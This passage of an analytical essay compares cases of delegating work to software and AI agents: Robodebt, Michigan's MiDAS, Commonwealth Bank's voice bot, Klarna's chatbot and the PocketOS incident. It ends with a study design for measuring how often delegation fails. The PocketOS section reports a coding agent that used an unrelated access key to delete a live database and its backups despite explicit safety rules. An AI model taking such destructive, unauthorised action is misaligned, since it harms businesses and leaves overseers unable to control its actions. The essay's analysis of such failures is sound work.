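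The gap between 85% and 44% also doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to send them. Those cases may have had stronger evidence of fraud from the start. A reversal means that the agency had accused someone of fraud without adequate evidence, but it doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers were slow to cooperate.

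Old cases made the problem worse. Government Technology reported that MiDAS processed cases going back to 2007, and that a consultant had warned in May 2014 that the original documents were often no longer available. A backlog of disputed invoices would likewise be a bad first task for a firm's agent if staff had left the invoices unresolved because the paperwork was missing.

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using MiDAS to decide fraud cases automatically in August 2015, 13 months before Australia fully launched Robodebt. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a further $20 million settlement, more than ten years after MiDAS began.

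### Two companies that wanted their staff back

Companies disclose much less about their mistakes. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. It had introduced an AI "voice bot" to triage incoming calls (Crozier, 2025, *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*). On 21 August the bank reversed the decision. In a statement carried by the Cootamundra Herald, it said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff.

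The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* gives more detail, though from one side of the dispute. The union said that calls were increasing while the bank claimed they were falling, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It also said managers had admitted they hadn't properly considered that the increase would last for months.

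This is weak evidence about whether the bot could do its job. Suppose staff answer 10,000 calls a week before a bot takes over a fifth of all calls. If customers then start making 13,000 calls a week, staff will have to answer 10,400, more than before, even though the bot works as planned. The bank seems to have overestimated the saving (S in the inequality for safe delegation) rather than underestimated the agent's errors.

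Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to have had a problem with quality. According to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*, the company froze hiring for non-engineering roles in December 2023. By May 2024, its chatbot was helping with two thirds of customer-service requests and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna estimated that the chatbot would raise its 2024 profit by $40 million.

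In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company was recruiting people again because its approach had led to "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He said it had given too much weight to cost in its evaluation. The figures Klarna had publicised fit this explanation, because a customer who gets a useless answer and returns the next day may count as two requests handled. Poor answers could therefore have made the chatbot appear to do more work.

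"Lower quality" could mean wrong answers, or correct answers that left customers annoyed. Without knowing which, nobody outside the company can tell what judgment the work required or how much harm the errors did. The harm presumably included lost time and frustration for customers.

News stories about the reversal also exaggerate the change. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reported that Klarna was still outsourcing work to a few thousand human agents, so the chatbot had never taken over the whole job. Siemiatkowski wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. If Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* is right that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents by early 2026, Klarna gave it more work while hiring people for the requests it handled badly. Klarna may well have been right to delegate the easy requests.

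### A routine job with access to everything

The incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, did involve a modern agent. Aquino (2026) interviewed the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. On 24 April 2026, Crane was using Cursor, a programming agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the company's system when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access key from an unrelated file. This deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds.

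Crane learned of the problem when systems went down and he started getting texts. Rental companies lost access to their reservations, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) recorded a 30-hour outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reported that the company eventually recovered the data, but warned that some of the details came from the agent's own account of its actions, which may be unreliable.

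The mismatched login details were an exception that required the agent to judge whether to fix the problem or ask. Crane said he had given it explicit safety rules, so he hadn't assumed it could work without guidance. But the safety of the job also depended on what the agent could access. A mistake confined to the test system might have wasted an hour's work, but the access key let the agent destroy data that other businesses needed to operate.

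Suppose an agent saves $20 each time it does a routine job, but once in 10,000 runs it deletes live data at a cost of $500,000. The expected loss is $50 a run, so the firm shouldn't use the agent. Yet the firm would have about a 95% chance of seeing no such accident in 500 runs, and might reasonably start to trust the agent. If the agent's key worked only on the test system, the job would become safe without the firm having to improve the agent or predict which exception it would mishandle.

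### How long it took to change course

The five organisations took anywhere from no time at all to more than three years to learn of their mistakes and act on them.

| Case | Who raised the problem | Time until the organisation changed course | Who bore the first costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Recipients, welfare groups and lawyers | 38 months from full launch | Recipients |
| MiDAS | Claimants, lawyers and politicians | 22 months from launch | Claimants |
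| Klarna | Its chief executive, in public | About 17 months from the hiring freeze | Probably customers |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and their union | Less than a month from the announcement | Staff |
| PocketOS | Texts as systems failed | Too late to prevent the deletion | PocketOS and its customers |

An error could be obvious to the people it harmed long before anyone stopped it. Many Robodebt recipients knew immediately that their debts were wrong, and newspapers were publishing many of their stories within about three months of the full launch. Michigan also had a warning in its backlog of appeals, which FOX 17 (2016) reported peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped automatic decisions. The backlog may have included other kinds of dispute.

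Robodebt continued despite complaints, partly because the department dealt with them one at a time. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts in those cases, as instructed, but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily learn about them. A company could do the same without meaning to. If different clerks promptly correct an agent's mistakes as individual suppliers complain, nobody may notice that the mistakes share a cause.

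The departments also felt little of the harm at first. In the inequality for safe delegation, L should include losses to everyone, but an organisation may count only its own. The Australian government expected Robodebt and a few related measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion of debts. These sums understate the harm, which included months of distress for people who owed nothing. At PocketOS, by contrast, the person who delegated the work learned of the damage almost at once.

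Staff who do the work can warn managers earlier than customers can, if managers listen to them. Commonwealth Bank's employees knew how busy the phones were. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when the government designs new programmes. Staff also have a reason to defend their jobs, so managers should check what they report, but Commonwealth Bank could have settled the question by checking its call records.

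### Delegating the comparison but keeping the decision

Australia's earlier process was a more successful use of software. Computers compared tax and welfare records and helped pick out the riskiest discrepancies, which compliance officers then investigated. Glenn cites official figures showing that, after contacting the person, officials dropped 17% of discrepancies in 2007–08 and 26% in 2009–10. The remaining 83% and 74% led to further action, which suggests that the software was good at finding cases worth an officer's time. The figures don't show how many overpayments it missed.

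Cabot Bank's cheque-reading software is another measured success. In both cases the organisation delegated a narrow step and could check the result against separate evidence, such as the customer's deposit slip.

The earlier Australian process may also have delegated too little, since officers left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined for lack of time. If many of those were real overpayments, ignoring them was expensive. The Royal Commission thought the 20,000 files already investigated each year probably contained most of the money. The department had chosen those files because they looked worst, so it couldn't expect the rest to yield as much. A firm could make a similar mistake by estimating an agent's savings from the cases its staff had thought most worth pursuing.

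The department might have gained more by automating the requests to employers for fortnightly pay records, so that officers could have handled more cases without guessing. A clearer example of under-delegation is the Medicare worksheet that Wenger's colleagues filled in by hand without understanding it. Wenger didn't measure what this cost the insurer, and such costs rarely lead to an inquiry.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

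Journalists and inquiries look for failures, so a collection of cases can't show how often firms choose the wrong tasks. Ten published failures among 10,000 delegations would mean that 0.1% were bad if every bad delegation was published, but 10% if only one in a hundred was.

In an IBM survey cited by Fortune, only one AI project in four delivered the promised return. Such surveys don't measure how often firms misjudge which tasks are safe to hand to agents, because a firm can choose a safe task and still save less than it expected, as Commonwealth Bank may have done.

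The published cases also probably underrepresent errors that benefit someone outside the firm, which are among those an accounts-payable department should worry about most. People facing false debts or accusations of fraud have a strong reason to complain, and a deleted database is hard to miss. A supplier who receives the same payment twice has much less reason to speak up.

To estimate how often firms misjudge tasks, researchers would have to choose which delegated tasks to study before knowing how they turned out. For example, they could recruit 100 firms, list every task those firms handed to agents in one month, and check a random sample of cases from each task a year later. They would also need to test agents on some of the tasks the firms had decided to keep.
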